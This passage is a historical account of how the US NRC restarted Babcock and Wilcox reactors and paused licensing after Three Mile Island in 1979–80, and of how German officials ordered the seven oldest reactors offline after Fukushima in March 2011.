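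The staff questioned seven of the 14 licensed operators on shift duty. The staff found that operators were unsure how to confirm natural circulation, and that several misunderstood the opening sequence of the Three Mile Island accident three months earlier. The utility gave extra training on both points, and the staff checked it. Everyone with a licence also sat a written examination, and anyone who scored below 90 per cent had to pass a different paper before returning to licensed duties.

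Denton cleared the plant to restart on 27 June, 60 days after it had shut down. In his letter, the NRC (1979) gave the utility seven days to propose new operating limits for the changed equipment and 30 days to supply a schedule for the long-term work. The crew also had to show in a low-power test that they could control the auxiliary feedwater by hand.

### Release dates

The dates below are those on which the NRC authorised operation, and each plant needed some time after that to reach full power.

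| Reactor | Date of order | Authorised to run |
|---|---|---|
| Oconee 1, 2 and 3 | 7 May 1979 | 18 May 1979 |
| Arkansas Nuclear One 1 | 17 May 1979 | 31 May 1979, and again on 15 June |
| Rancho Seco | 7 May 1979 | 27 June 1979 |
| Crystal River 3 | 16 May 1979 | 6 July 1979 |
| Davis-Besse 1 | 16 May 1979 | 6 July 1979 |
| Three Mile Island 1 | 2 July 1979 | 29 May 1985 |

Duke was quickest because it had written the terms and started early. The NRC's *Notice of Authorization to Resume Operation* for Oconee shows that Duke's order staggered the shutdowns. Unit 3 shut down on 28 April, and unless Duke finished the work first, a second unit had to follow on 12 May and the last on 19 May. Denton cleared all three on 18 May. Until Duke had finished modifying the emergency feedwater system, it had to keep a worker beside each of the system's pumps with a direct line to that unit's control room.

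Davis-Besse had to meet seven conditions. After Three Mile Island, its owners had to review their earlier analysis of the September 1977 incident, in which the relief valve had stuck open. They needed sixteen supplementary letters to satisfy the NRC staff, according to the agency's *Notice of Authorization to Resume Operation* for the plant.

At Arkansas Nuclear One the release lasted two days. While the plant was returning to power, an NRC inspector watching a routine test of main feedwater valves noticed that operators had switched off the automatic start of the emergency feedwater, which they did not want running during the test. The written procedure did not include this step, so it also had no step for switching the system back on. On 2 June the agency ordered the plant into cold shutdown, with the reactor water well below boiling point. The owner had to review how it wrote and approved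 procedures, check existing ones for missing safety steps, and make sure that staff did not add steps of their own. Inspectors confirmed the work, and the plant received its second release on 15 June, according to the NRC's *Order Action* (1979).

This was almost the same fault that had left Three Mile Island without auxiliary feedwater, and it happened at a plant whose feedwater procedures the NRC had approved on 31 May. The staff had checked the measures on the list, but the operators made their mistake during a routine test that the list did not cover. An inspector at the plant caught it, and the later releases could take account of it.

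The commissioners took little part in the individual releases. On 3 July Denton sent them his draft papers for Crystal River and proposed to issue them by 6 July unless they wanted a briefing. He issued the release on 6 July.

### Whether a hearing had to come first

The 7 May order gave anyone whose interests it might affect 20 days to request a hearing. Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, requested one for Rancho Seco, as did Gary Hursh and Richard Castro, two members of the utility's board. On 8 June Friends of the Earth argued that the hearing had to come before the restart, citing transcripts of the commissioners' meetings on 25 and 27 April as evidence that they had intended this.

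The Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected the argument on 21 June, six days before Denton released the plant. The commissioners found no such intention in the transcripts and no law that required a prior hearing. They wrote that "mere speculation" that a hearing might turn up new facts did not justify keeping a reactor shut, since the agency could take further action if necessary. They did order a hearing on whether the five short-term actions were "necessary and sufficient" for a safe response to feedwater failures until the long-term work was done, whether the utility should have to do that work promptly, and whether it would be enough. Opponents could also challenge the staff's finding that the five actions were complete, but a challenge would not stop the plant from running.

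The May order favoured the commissioners because a request for a hearing would not delay its immediate effect. This applied to the restart terms as well as the shutdown, so outsiders could not postpone the restart by requesting a hearing.

Friends of the Earth had a stronger argument on the merits than on the transcripts. The hearing was meant to decide whether the five actions were the right test, but the NRC let the plant run on the assumption that they were before the hearing had settled the question. The utility and the NRC staff had agreed on the list within days, without involving outsiders. Once the reactor was back in service, its owner had less reason to hurry the hearing, and a board that found a gap in the list would have had to shut down a working plant.

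The argument against requiring a hearing before restart was that the utility still held a valid licence and hearings take a long time. The board in this case heard evidence from February to May 1980 and ruled in May 1981. Under such a requirement, any person with enough of a stake to qualify for a hearing could have extended a two-month shutdown to about two years. A narrower hearing on the five actions alone might have finished sooner, but the commissioners did not discuss one in their order.

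Friends of the Earth and several residents asked a federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, to suspend the order of 21 June. Three judges refused on 12 July in a one-paragraph ruling, *Friends of the Earth, Inc. v. United States of America* (1979). They read the Commission's two orders and the exhibits together as a finding that Rancho Seco "presently can be operated with reasonable safety". They held that they had to defer to the agency's expert judgment unless it was arbitrary or unlawful, and they could not find that it was.

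The judges had to infer that finding. In the order before the court, the commissioners had noted that the staff considered the five actions complete, but had left the question of whether they were sufficient to the later hearing. On the day of the ruling, the California Energy Commission made the same distinction in its *Resolution No. 79-0702-1* (1979). It objected that the restart showed only that the utility had met the terms of the order, not that the plant was safe. It also cited an NRC staff count of 27 feedwater failures and similar transients in a year at the nine Babcock and Wilcox reactors, a rate 50 per cent above that of other pressurized water reactors. The judges' reading is defensible, because the commissioners would hardly have let the plant run if they had thought it unsafe. But a refusal to suspend an order is a preliminary step, and one paragraph settles little about whether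 a regulator may restart a class of plants before it hears objections.

### What the hearing found

Hursh and Castro withdrew from the case in February 1980, and Friends of the Earth left before the evidentiary hearing began, leaving the California Energy Commission as the only active critic. The licensing board, a panel that decides contested cases for the NRC, took over most of the departed parties' questions. It placed the burden of proof on the utility because the utility had proposed the measures under review.

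On 18 May 1981 the board concluded that the five actions had been necessary and sufficient for the interim. It also found that the long-term work and the further changes completed and under way were together enough for continued operation. Nobody appealed, but the NRC's Appeal Board reviewed such decisions on its own initiative, and in October 1981 it asked for more information before it would confirm the result. Fitzgerald (1981), in *Review of ALAB-655*, summarised its questions for the commissioners. The utility should have upgraded the new trip to safety grade by June 1980, but the Appeal Board could not tell from the record whether it had, or what the utility had done about the recommendations of the control system study.

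The Appeal Board also noticed that the new trip, one of the 1979 changes, would stop the reactor more often, which would probably set off the emergency injection more often. Each injection sends cold water through hot nozzles, which can take only a limited number of such shocks. The Appeal Board found no solid basis for the plant's limit and ordered an analysis of it. The NRC's lawyers passed the case to the commissioners for information, as a matter of minor significance.

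### Three Mile Island 1

The NRC followed the opposite rule for the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island and required a hearing before any restart. It set the terms of that hearing on 9 August 1979. The reactor shared its design with the others, but the commissioners also had doubts specific to this site about the competence of the company that had run the damaged unit, the emergency plans for the area, and the effect of the clean-up next door on a working reactor.

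The hearing began in October 1980. In 1981 the licensing board ruled largely in the company's favour, but it had to reopen the case after it emerged that operators had cheated in licensing examinations. Late that year the company found widespread corrosion in the steam generator tubes, which took a long time to repair. A group of residents argued that federal environmental law required the NRC to study the psychological harm of a restart. An appeals court agreed, but the Supreme Court unanimously overturned its ruling in April 1983, in *Metropolitan Edison Co. v. People Against Nuclear Energy*. In 1984 the company also settled, with a plea, a criminal case over falsified leak measurements at Unit 2.

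The Nuclear Regulatory Commission voted 4–1 on 29 May 1985 to allow Three Mile Island Unit 1 to restart. Further court challenges delayed the restart until October, when the reactor ran for the first time in more than six and a half years.

The hearing accounts for only part of the delay in restarting Three Mile Island Unit 1. The corroded tubes alone would have kept the reactor closed for a long time, and misconduct by operators and managers gave the NRC good reason to look again. Those inquiries, in 1981 and later years, revealed the cheating and the state of the company's management, which the staff's checks at Rancho Seco had not covered. Meanwhile, the owner could not use a plant that the accident had not damaged, and the commissioners had no deadline for a decision.

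### Whether the fixes worked

The first correction was to the April instruction to keep some coolant pumps running during a leak, under which all the Babcock and Wilcox plants had restarted. The manufacturer had checked leaks in which the pumps ran throughout and leaks in which the crew stopped them at once. At the NRC staff's request, it then calculated what would happen if the pumps failed partway through. For holes of roughly two to six inches (5 to 15 centimetres), the core could lose its water cover for about ten minutes, according to the NRC's *Summary of Meeting Held on July 18, 1979* (1979). Babcock and Wilcox thought such a hole highly unlikely because its reactors had no pipe openings of that size. The staff doubted that the danger range was so exact, and the NRC reversed the instruction less than three weeks after releasing the last plant.

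A more serious test came at Crystal River on 26 February 1980, when the plant lost power to some of its instruments while running. False signals reached the control system, and the relief valve opened and let coolant escape into the containment building. The higher opening pressure set in 1979 did not prevent this because an electrical fault had opened the valve. The crew kept the core cooled, and the fuel was undamaged.

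The staff met the owners of the other Babcock and Wilcox reactors within a week, and twice more that month. On 14 April Denton signed the NRC's *Confirmatory Order* (1980) for Rancho Seco, which was then closed for refuelling. Before it restarted, the utility had to show operators clearly which instruments had failed, test the effects of such failures, and correct the wiring that could open the valve. Denton wrote that operating Babcock and Wilcox plants needed these measures too. Unlike the May 1979 orders, this one applied to a shutdown the owner had already planned. The NRC (1980) warned the utility in the covering letter that further action might be necessary.

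In 1985 two of the seven reactors had serious incidents. On 9 June Davis-Besse lost its main feedwater. An operator pressed the wrong buttons, cutting off auxiliary feedwater to both steam generators, and both auxiliary pumps then stopped. Valves would not reopen from the control room, so workers ran to open them and restart the pumps by hand. The steam generators boiled dry, and the relief valve again stuck open for a time. The crew restored feedwater before the core was damaged. The plant stayed closed until the end of 1986.

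On 26 December Rancho Seco's integrated control system lost power. The valves it controlled moved to half-open, and too much cold feedwater entered the steam generators. The reactor water cooled by about 180 degrees Fahrenheit (100 Celsius) in less than half an hour. Overcooling on that scale can crack a reactor vessel that is still under pressure. The utility had not yet installed the separate feedwater controls it had planned after Three Mile Island. Rancho Seco did not run again until 1988, and Sacramento's voters closed it for good in June 1989.

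In January 1986 the NRC asked the owners to reassess the whole design. Their joint programme looked for ways to reduce how often the plants shut down and to simplify their behaviour afterwards. The control system was one of its main subjects. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which had called for a general shutdown in April 1979, petitioned for one in February 1987. The NRC staff refused that October, and the owners made the changes without a second class-wide halt.

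None of the reactors allowed to restart in 1979 later melted its fuel, so the fixes were at least adequate for the danger that prompted them. They dealt well with the direct sequence from lost feedwater to an open relief valve, but poorly with control system failures, which the NRC staff had originally wanted studied before any restart. Crystal River in 1980 and Rancho Seco in 1985 both lost electrical power to instruments or controls. An earlier study might not have prevented either event, but it would have brought the problem to the NRC's attention while the plants were still shut and their owners had a strong reason to act.

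### Who paid

The NRC did not compensate the owners for the weeks of lost production. A utility with a closed reactor had to burn more coal or oil, or buy electricity from neighbouring utilities. State regulators usually let private companies pass these costs on in their bills, so customers bore much of the expense. The Sacramento utility was a public body without shareholders, so its customers had to cover the full amount. Because the owners had consented to the orders, they had little basis for a claim over the halt, unlike the German owners who later sued for damages.

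The cost was much higher at Three Mile Island. Pennsylvania's utility commission stopped the companies from earning a return on Unit 2 and, in 1980, on Unit 1, though it let them recover the cost of replacement electricity from customers. Shareholders lost their income from both reactors, and the parent company, General Public Utilities, stopped paying dividends in 1980.

To recover its losses, General Public Utilities sued Babcock and Wilcox, which had built the reactor, for failing to warn it after the 1977 incident at Davis-Besse. They settled during the trial, in January 1983, for $37 million in discounts on future services. General Public Utilities also claimed about $4 billion from the United States government, arguing that the NRC had known of the same incident and negligently failed to alert other owners.

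Federal law allows people to sue the government for negligence, but it exempts officials' discretionary policy decisions. The trial court let the case proceed. The Third Circuit appeals court reversed that decision in 1984, holding that the exemption covered how the NRC chose to gather and pass on safety information, and the Supreme Court declined to take the case in 1985. The NRC therefore owed the owners no damages for not telling them about the warning signs, though it had the authority to close every reactor that shared a fault.

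## The American pause in licensing new reactors, 1979 to 1980

The NRC had to issue orders to close the Babcock and Wilcox reactors that were already running, but it could keep new reactors closed by not licensing them. Owners of new reactors had no order to contest, and the NRC did not have to show that a plant was dangerous, because a utility without a licence has to persuade the agency that its plant is safe. Halting a reactor before it has ever run also carries less risk, because its fresh fuel gives off almost no heat and does not need continued cooling.

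### How the pause took shape

The licensing pause has no exact starting date, because the NRC stopped issuing licences months before the commissioners adopted a formal policy. In reply to a letter of 4 May 1979 that asked for a moratorium at one plant, the NRC wrote that it would license no new reactors until it finished evaluating the accident.

On 4 October, the commissioners voted 5–0 to approve an interim policy statement that set out this practice. According to *Discussion of Procedures for Commission Review of License Applications* (Chilk, 1979), the staff could keep reviewing applications and presenting evidence to the licensing boards, and the boards could still decide individual issues. But no board was to authorise a licence, and the NRC would issue none unless the commissioners acted.

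On 5 November the NRC announced that it would stop issuing construction permits and operating licences. Four days later, a notice in the Federal Register suspended the rule under which a licensing board's approval normally took effect at once, so the commissioners had to clear each new licence themselves. They expected the pause to last "many months" for finished plants and longer for plants that still needed a construction permit.

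In November 1978 the NRC expected to issue 14 operating licences in the two fiscal years ending in September 1980. Only a few of those plants were close to ready when the pause began, including Sequoyah 1 in Tennessee, North Anna 2 in Virginia, Salem 2 in New Jersey and Diablo Canyon 1 in California, all with Westinghouse reactors. The pause applied to all unlicensed reactors, whatever their design. North Anna 1 and Salem 1, which already had licences, kept running while the second units at their sites sat idle.

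Meanwhile the staff worked mainly on operating plants, which the NRC put ahead of those awaiting construction permits. In September 1979 the NRC (1979) had written to the owners of all operating reactors, asking them to commit within 30 days to a programme from its Lessons Learned Task Force. The task force had proposed 20 licensing requirements in 12 areas, which owners were to meet in two stages over 16 months. The staff added others, including a vent that operators could open remotely to release gas trapped at the top of the reactor system, and instruments to track pressure, water and hydrogen in the containment building. Owners also had to provide an on-site adviser with engineering training to help the crew make sense of an accident. New plants would later have to meet much the same requirements.

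### Eight votes for a moratorium, and no majority

Two weeks after the accident, President Carter appointed a twelve-member commission of inquiry under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. Its report, published on 30 October, found that the NRC as then organised could not ensure an acceptable level of safety, but did not recommend a moratorium. Eight members had voted for some form of halt to new construction permits, but no version had won the seven votes that the commission's rules required. Members explained this outcome at a hearing that the U.S. Congress published as *Report of the President's Commission on Three Mile Island Accident* (1980).

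The inquiry's members had disagreed about how a halt should end. Kemeny wanted no new permits until the President and Congress had "an adequate opportunity" to consider the findings. Six members voted for this, four voted against and two abstained. Harry McPherson, a lawyer, opposed it because nobody could say whether an adequate opportunity meant a month or three years. He proposed stopping new permits until the NRC adopted rules that kept reactors away from centres of population. This also got six votes, with three against and three abstentions. Kemeny rejected it because the NRC, whose judgement the inquiry had just condemned, could have ended the halt by announcing a new siting policy. Other members favoured a flat two years, but McPherson objected that the halt would then expire even if Congress did nothing.

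Patrick Haggerty voted against every version. He did not think the commission's examination of one plant, one utility and one reactor maker justified stopping a whole industry. Anne Trunk, who lived near Three Mile Island, said that nobody had shown how an open-ended halt would make any plant safer. Carolyn Lewis, who favored a halt, pointed out that six votes to three was a majority of those who had taken a position. Kemeny replied that the members had adopted the voting rule unanimously.

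The NRC had avoided this difficulty in May 1979 because each Babcock and Wilcox owner had a list of tasks to complete. The Kemeny commission ended up with a similar solution. Its unanimous eighth recommendation on the NRC, which Haggerty drafted, said that before the agency issued any construction permit or operating licence it should do three things, case by case:

- assess whether the plant needed the safety improvements that the various inquiries had recommended;
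- review whether the utility was competent to run it and trained its operators properly;
- make the licence conditional on an approved state and local emergency plan.

Members disagreed on whether this was a moratorium. The physicist Theodore Taylor thought it was, since no plant yet met the conditions. McPherson said that some of the absent members had not believed they were voting for one. The recommendation allowed the halt to be lifted for each plant separately, so one slow utility could not hold up the rest. It went further than the failed proposals in one respect, by covering operating licences as well as construction permits.

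### The case for a longer halt

Representative Edward Markey of Massachusetts told the Kemeny commission that it lacked the courage of its convictions. He said it had found a fault in the car and wanted to repair it while the car was still moving. Morris Udall, who chaired the House subcommittee on energy, had opposed a moratorium before the accident but now leaned towards a conditional one, to last until the regulators and the industry had both corrected their problems.

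Senator Gary Hart made a narrower argument that was harder to answer. The inquiry had called the NRC's siting rules flawed and wanted new reactors built in remote places, but some of the plants awaiting construction permits were not. An owner can retrain a crew or rebuild a control room after a plant opens, but cannot move the plant. This argument supports a halt to construction permits but has much less bearing on finished reactors, whose sites utilities had chosen years earlier. Senator Alan Simpson answered the general case for a halt by saying that a lead time of 12 years or more had almost amounted to a moratorium even before the accident.

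Both houses of Congress rejected a legislated halt. On 17 July 1979 the Senate voted 57 to 35 against an amendment by Hart and Edward Kennedy that would have stopped new construction permits for six months from January 1980, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *1979 Scorecard Vote* (1979). The House Interior Committee voted 23 to 7 for a moratorium on construction permits, but on 29 November the House defeated Markey's six-month version by 254 to 135. The Carter administration opposed both amendments. The League, an environmental campaign group that wanted the halt, conceded in its *Nuclear Construction Moratorium* (1979) that Markey's amendment was partly symbolic. It would have affected six to eight plants at most, and the NRC had already stopped issuing permits on its own authority.

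The defeats did not bind the NRC, which continued to withhold operating licences as well, though neither amendment had proposed this. Its five commissioners had imposed a wider halt than Congress was willing to vote for. They had not named an end date, which a statute would have fixed.

### The industry's objection and Carter's deadline

Carl Walske, president of the Atomic Industrial Forum, the industry's trade association, attacked the pause the day after the NRC announced it. His statement is attached to Mitte (1979), *Nuclear Regulatory Commission November 5th decision on Nuclear Construction Permits*, a private citizen's protest to Denton. Walske feared an open-ended delay and asked the NRC to publish an agenda and a schedule. He said each idle reactor cost consumers about $2 million a week in interest alone, or $52 million over six months. He also thought it illogical to hold back a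 handful of new reactors that had benefited fully from the lessons of Three Mile Island while the NRC, based on the same lessons, accepted about 70 others, including some of their twins, as safe to run.

As the point about the twins suggests, the NRC's choice is hard to justify by the risk of individual plants. It makes more sense on practical grounds. Closing 70 reactors would have removed about a tenth of the country's electricity, while delaying a new plant removed none of the existing supply. Builders can also change pipes and wiring more easily before a plant becomes radioactive, and reviewing licences took staff away from checking reactors that were already running. The NRC's own Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, did not think the new plants were more dangerous.

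On 7 December, President Carter responded to the Kemeny report in *President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island Remarks Announcing Actions* (Carter, 1979). He endorsed the pause but urged the NRC to finish its work within six months. He said the country could not abandon nuclear power or impose "a lengthy moratorium", because events in Iran showed the danger of relying on imported oil and one nuclear plant could replace 35,000 barrels a day. Carter could only urge the NRC to act, because it is independent and its commissioners made the licensing decisions. He could choose their chairman, however, and he replaced Joseph Hendrie with another commissioner, John Ahearne, until he could appoint someone from outside.

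### Low-power licences and the list of requirements

Four days after Carter's statement, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Comments on the Pause in Licensing* (1979) proposed ending the pause in stages. The committee believed that the next six to twelve reactors could open without undue risk to the public on the same terms as those already running, though it favoured considering further improvements plant by plant. Meanwhile, it suggested that the NRC could let finished reactors run at up to about 5 per cent of full power. Extended tests at that level would yield safety data and give crews extra practice, but utilities rarely did them because they took time. If the country ran short of electricity, plants that met the task force's requirements could also test at 50 or 75 per cent, then shut down and remain ready for use.

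Low-power testing carries a small risk because the reactor produces little decay heat after shutdown. An hour after shutdown from full power, a reactor designed for 3,400 megawatts of heat would still give off about 34 megawatts. After a run at 5 per cent power, it would give off under 2 megawatts.

The commissioners quickly acted on the idea. On 28 February 1980 they approved a licence for the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, to load fuel at Sequoyah 1 and test it at low power, as Denton explained in an April letter (NRC, 1980). North Anna 2 and Salem 2 received similar licences that spring. North Anna 2 received the first full-power licence in August 1980, about two months after Carter's deadline, and Sequoyah 1 followed in September.

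Between these two steps, the NRC published an action plan in May 1980, and in June the commissioners adopted a list of requirements for new operating licences. Much like the restart terms for the Babcock and Wilcox reactors, the list specified what a plant had to do before loading fuel, before running at full power and later, by a fixed date. The commissioners described the list as a necessary and sufficient response to the accident. At first, opponents in a licensing hearing could argue that a plant did not meet the requirements, but not that the requirements were insufficient. The commissioners dropped that restriction in December.

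Applicants for construction permits waited much longer. In April 1980 the NRC did not expect to finish any permit review before October 1981, and it did not issue special requirements for these plants until January 1982. None of the plants still waiting for a permit by then was ever built. The backlog of operating licences did not clear at once either. The Environmental Law Reporter (1981) described a "licensing logjam", which a federal appeals court had made worse by ruling that the NRC must hold a hearing before amending a licence if anyone with standing requested one.

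### Orders had already collapsed

Utilities in the United States had almost stopped ordering reactors years before the pause, so the pause alone does not explain why reactor building ended. They ordered about 40 in 1973, nearly 30 in 1974, and about a dozen in total over the next four years. They eventually cancelled every reactor ordered after 1973. The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the USA* dates the last construction start before 2013 to 1977, two years before the accident.

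*Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry*, a history of the period, attributes the decline to recession, rising costs and flat demand for electricity. It says utilities cancelled plants totalling nearly 130,000 megawatts in 1974. That figure probably includes postponements, since it equals well over 100 large reactors, but the decline is still clear. The NRC's planners were slow to accept it. At the end of August 1979 the agency still projected 27 new applications over two fiscal years, although it had received none since 1978.

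Utilities continued to cancel planned reactors during the pause, and the NRC listed twelve given up since September 1979. Seven were to have been made by Babcock and Wilcox, which also made the Three Mile Island reactor. This suggests that the accident contributed more than the pause, which applied to every make. But the evidence is uncertain, because four of the seven belonged to a single group of Ohio and Pennsylvania utilities that also faced lower demand. The pause may have hastened some cancellations because owners did not know when they would get a permit. It mostly just delayed plants that were already well advanced. By the end of the 1980s, the NRC had licensed some 40 more reactors for full power, all begun before the accident.

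## How Germany ordered its oldest reactors off in March 2011

Germany had 17 licensed reactors when the tsunami reached Fukushima on Friday 11 March 2011. A law extending their operating lives had been in force only since December. By the following Friday, state ministries had ordered the oldest reactors to stay off the grid for three months.

The fullest account of that week comes from a committee of inquiry in Hesse, the state where RWE ran two reactors at Biblis. The state parliament set it up after a court found Hesse's shutdown orders unlawful in 2013. The committee questioned officials and politicians, including Chancellor Angela Merkel, and published its findings in the *Bericht des Untersuchungsausschusses 19/1* (Hessischer Landtag, 2016). The witnesses were recalling events from about four years earlier, and because RWE wanted damages, Hessian and federal politicians each had an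 interest in attributing the halt to the other's government.

### The first weekend

The reactor safety department of the federal environment ministry spent the first hours on radiation protection and on how well German plants would withstand earthquakes. On Saturday 12 March the department's head, Gerald Hennenhöfer, advised the minister, Norbert Röttgen, to have every plant in the country reviewed, because nobody could yet tell how far the accident applied to German plants.

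Röttgen told the committee that Fukushima had counted as a safe plant under the assumptions experts used before the accident. Those assumptions had turned out to be wrong in a highly industrialised country, so he argued that Germany had to ask whether its own were right. This argument did not depend on a tsunami reaching Germany. It was a good reason to review every plant, but not to treat old plants differently from new ones, and the ministry had to supply a reason for that later.

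Merkel told reporters that evening that Germany faced neither earthquakes nor waves of that force, and that she still considered nuclear power justifiable as a bridging technology. But she said a country with high safety standards could not carry on as before when Japan, which also had high standards, had failed to prevent the accident. In 2015 she told the committee that she had seen no direct parallel with German plants. But she had always thought events such as a plane crashing into a reactor highly improbable, and after Fukushima she found that harder to say.

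Gerrit Niehaus, whose working group handled the federal supervision of power plants, asked his staff where German plants might fall short of the latest science and technology, and the group began to list possible improvements. He described the result as a list of ideals that nobody had designed as the basis for an order. By Monday the group was proposing that all plants carry out the measures at short notice, before their owners used any of the extra electricity volumes granted in 2010. A plant could have kept running on its old allowance while its owner did the work.

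On Saturday Guntram Finke, who headed nuclear supervision in the Hessian environment ministry, reviewed the earthquake and flood risks at the Biblis plant with the president and the chief geologist of the state's environment and geology office. They saw no need to act. The plant already had stronger earthquake protection as a result of a report by the Öko-Institut, an environmental research institute. That evening Lucia Puttrich, the state's environment minister, said publicly that Biblis was safe, and drew criticism for it.

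### Monday: a suspension that would have stopped one reactor

On the morning of 14 March, Guido Westerwelle, the foreign minister and vice-chancellor, used the word "moratorium" in a radio interview. Volker Bouffier, the premier of Hesse, heard it on his way to a Christian Democratic leadership meeting in Berlin. Puttrich also learned of the plan from the radio. No federal official had consulted the states.

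Merkel told the committee that the idea was at first purely political. The government would go back to the legal position before the extension and take three months to think and to review the plants. She announced this at a press conference on Monday afternoon. When a reporter asked whether reactors that had already used up their old allowances would have to shut down, she said that would be the consequence. She thought talks with the operators would be enough, without parliament changing the law.

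The plan was legally flawed because the cabinet could not suspend the allowances on its own. Article 20(3) of the Basic Law binds the cabinet to statutes, which only the constitutional courts can suspend provisionally. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages found that the constitutional lawyers who commented in the newspapers that week all agreed that changing the allowances required a federal law. On 17 March the Bundestag passed a resolution supporting the government, but because a resolution is not a statute, it could not suspend the allowances.

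The plan also would not have stopped most of the oldest plants, because they had not yet used up their 2002 allowances. Merkel explained the next day that only Neckarwestheim 1 would have had to stop. Biblis A had enough left to run until about June, and Isar 1 could have run past the end of the three months. According to Finke's department, Biblis B had enough for two more years. Some of these figures were disputed. The Bundestag's researchers, who relied on a newspaper chart, thought Isar 1 had also used up its allowance, and a Hessian state secretary remembered Biblis A having none left except what RWE could transfer to it from Mülheim-Kärlich. By any of these accounts, several of the oldest reactors would have kept running.

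The committee concluded that Merkel had assumed on Monday that the suspension would affect the oldest plants, including both Biblis reactors. The Hessian government, which watched her press conference on television before holding its own, read her words literally and decided that Biblis was not affected. That evening it announced that Biblis A would go off the grid in June for eight months, which was its planned maintenance outage. Bouffier told the committee that this reading had puzzled him even then, because a safety review that left out the old plants made little sense.

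### Section 19(3) and the seven oldest

While the party leaderships met on Monday, Hennenhöfer looked for a way to enforce the halt. Around midday he proposed section 19(3) of the Atomic Energy Act to Röttgen and his state secretary, Jürgen Becker. He offered them no alternative in case a state rejected this legal basis. He also left out Niehaus's working group, which would normally have handled the matter and had legal doubts about using section 19(3).

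Röttgen told the committee that the moratorium was "a political term and not a legal instrument". The legal instrument was a separate administrative order for each reactor, based on section 19(3). This distinction answered the objection that the government was suspending a statute, since the extension remained law and the supervisors were using a power they had held since 1959. But the government now had to prove that the state of a particular plant might endanger people, whereas on Monday afternoon the question had been how much electricity a plant was entitled to produce.

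By Tuesday the ministry had settled on the seven oldest reactors, defined as those that had entered service by the end of 1980. Hennenhöfer had proposed the selection. He told the committee his main reasons were that nobody knew at the time what had happened in Japan, and that the methods for calculating a plant's resistance to earthquakes might be wrong everywhere. The designs of the seven dated from the 1970s, so he thought it proportionate to take them off the grid, but only for as long as the review lasted. Röttgen added that technical knowledge had advanced since the older plants were designed, so the safety assumptions behind them were more likely to be out of date. He no longer remembered the exact cut-off year but insisted that it rested on a technical criterion.

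Merkel said the older plants would be shut down because their review would be extensive and the ministry thought it best to do it while they were not running. She also pointed out that the law of December 2010 already distinguished between old and new plants. It had granted the seven oldest an average of eight more years and the other ten an average of 14.

The ministry therefore reused a cutoff that parliament had set three months earlier for a different purpose, so nobody had to argue about which plants belonged on the list. But reusing it weakens the claim that the plants posed a danger. In December 2010 the government and its majority in parliament had thought the seven safe enough to run for eight more years, and the accident had not changed the plants themselves.

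The table lists the seven and Krümmel, the eighth reactor that Germany closed in 2011. Each date is the day an operator took a running plant off the grid.

| Reactor | Operator | Type | In service since | Status in March 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biblis A | RWE | Pressurized water | 1975 | Shut down on 18 March |
| Neckarwestheim 1 | EnBW | Pressurized water | 1976 | Shut down on 16 March |
| Biblis B | RWE | Pressurized water | 1977 | In maintenance since 25 February |
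| Brunsbüttel | Vattenfall | Boiling water | 1977 | Off since 2007 |
| Isar 1 | E.ON | Boiling water | 1979 | Shut down on 17 March |
| Unterweser | E.ON | Pressurized water | 1979 | Shut down on 18 March |
| Philippsburg 1 | EnBW | Boiling water | 1980 | Shut down on 16 March |
| Krümmel | Vattenfall | Boiling water | 1984 | Off since 2007 |

Krümmel was too new to meet the age criterion. It is counted with the seven older reactors because it was already out of service for repairs and because the law passed that summer closed it too. It had been offline since 2007, apart from a failed restart in 2009. Only five of the eight reactors were producing electricity when the tsunami struck, so the halt shut down five and kept the other three offline.

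### Why the government did not pass a law

A short statute would have avoided most of the legal questions about section 19(3). Röttgen recalled that the idea came up over the weekend and that the ministry quickly dropped it. He argued that the state could not spend months on legislation before acting if the safety assumptions behind a plant might be wrong. In his view, it was the supervisory authority's job to deal with a possible danger at an individual plant, and parliament would decide later about the future of nuclear power. Ronald Pofalla, who ran Merkel's office, thought that even the fastest bill would have taken several weeks. Merkel did not remember any serious discussion of a bill.

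On 17 March the Social Democrats, then in opposition, offered to help pass a joint shutdown law the following week. Merkel declined in the Bundestag because the Atomic Energy Act already allowed the authorities to stop a plant temporarily while they clarified a new situation. The offer shows that a law was possible within weeks, though the Bundesrat would also have had to consider it. Most of the seven plants were already off the grid by then, so the authorities could have ordered a brief stop first and had parliament confirm it afterwards. The committee's witnesses did not mention this combination.

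A law also carried a financial risk for the federation. In a second paper, *„Moratorium“ zur Laufzeitverlängerung*, finished on 4 April, the parliamentary research staff concluded that parliament could probably cut the allowances without expropriating the owners, but that a drastic cut might require compensation (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2011). Röttgen denied that he had thought about damages when he chose the legal basis.

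### Tuesday in the Chancellery

On the morning of 15 March Merkel, Röttgen, Pofalla and the economics minister, Rainer Brüderle, met the premiers of the five states with nuclear plants: Baden-Württemberg, Bavaria, Hesse, Lower Saxony and Schleswig-Holstein. Röttgen explained section 19(3) and the plan to stop the seven oldest reactors. Merkel said that the discussion had been political, not legal, and that she had found Röttgen's reasoning plausible. Pofalla found it comical to imagine the participants debating how to interpret individual clauses.

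Röttgen did not tell the premiers that his own specialists had legal doubts, and the Chancellery did not check the legal basis because it considered that his ministry's responsibility. The six governments therefore relied on one minister's account of the law when they agreed to a halt, and one head of department had worked out that account in less than a day.

That day Merkel corrected what she had said on Monday. She told the press that the government had examined what the suspension would mean in practice and concluded that an official order on safety grounds was the right way to review the older plants. In 2015 she described her Monday statement to the committee as a first approach that was not yet fully worked out. She considered the change sensible because a safety review ought to begin with the older plants.

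### Who had decided

In the afternoon Röttgen met the state environment ministers to settle the details. The states had to issue the orders, but Röttgen could have instructed them to do so. The federal government would then have made the decision, and the states would only have carried it out. He gave no instruction, so each state decided for itself.

Röttgen and Hennenhöfer told the committee that they had ruled out instructions. Röttgen said an instruction would have meant imposing a decision on an unwilling state, whereas he had proposed joint action in which each state used its own powers. According to Hennenhöfer, the premiers asked the ministry for help wording the orders uniformly, and he told them at once that the text would not be an instruction. He conceded that not everyone in the room might have heard this or seen it the same way. Röttgen denied the premiers had asked for such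 help, but Merkel confirmed that his ministry was to send the states the arguments. Pofalla did not remember any discussion of instructions.

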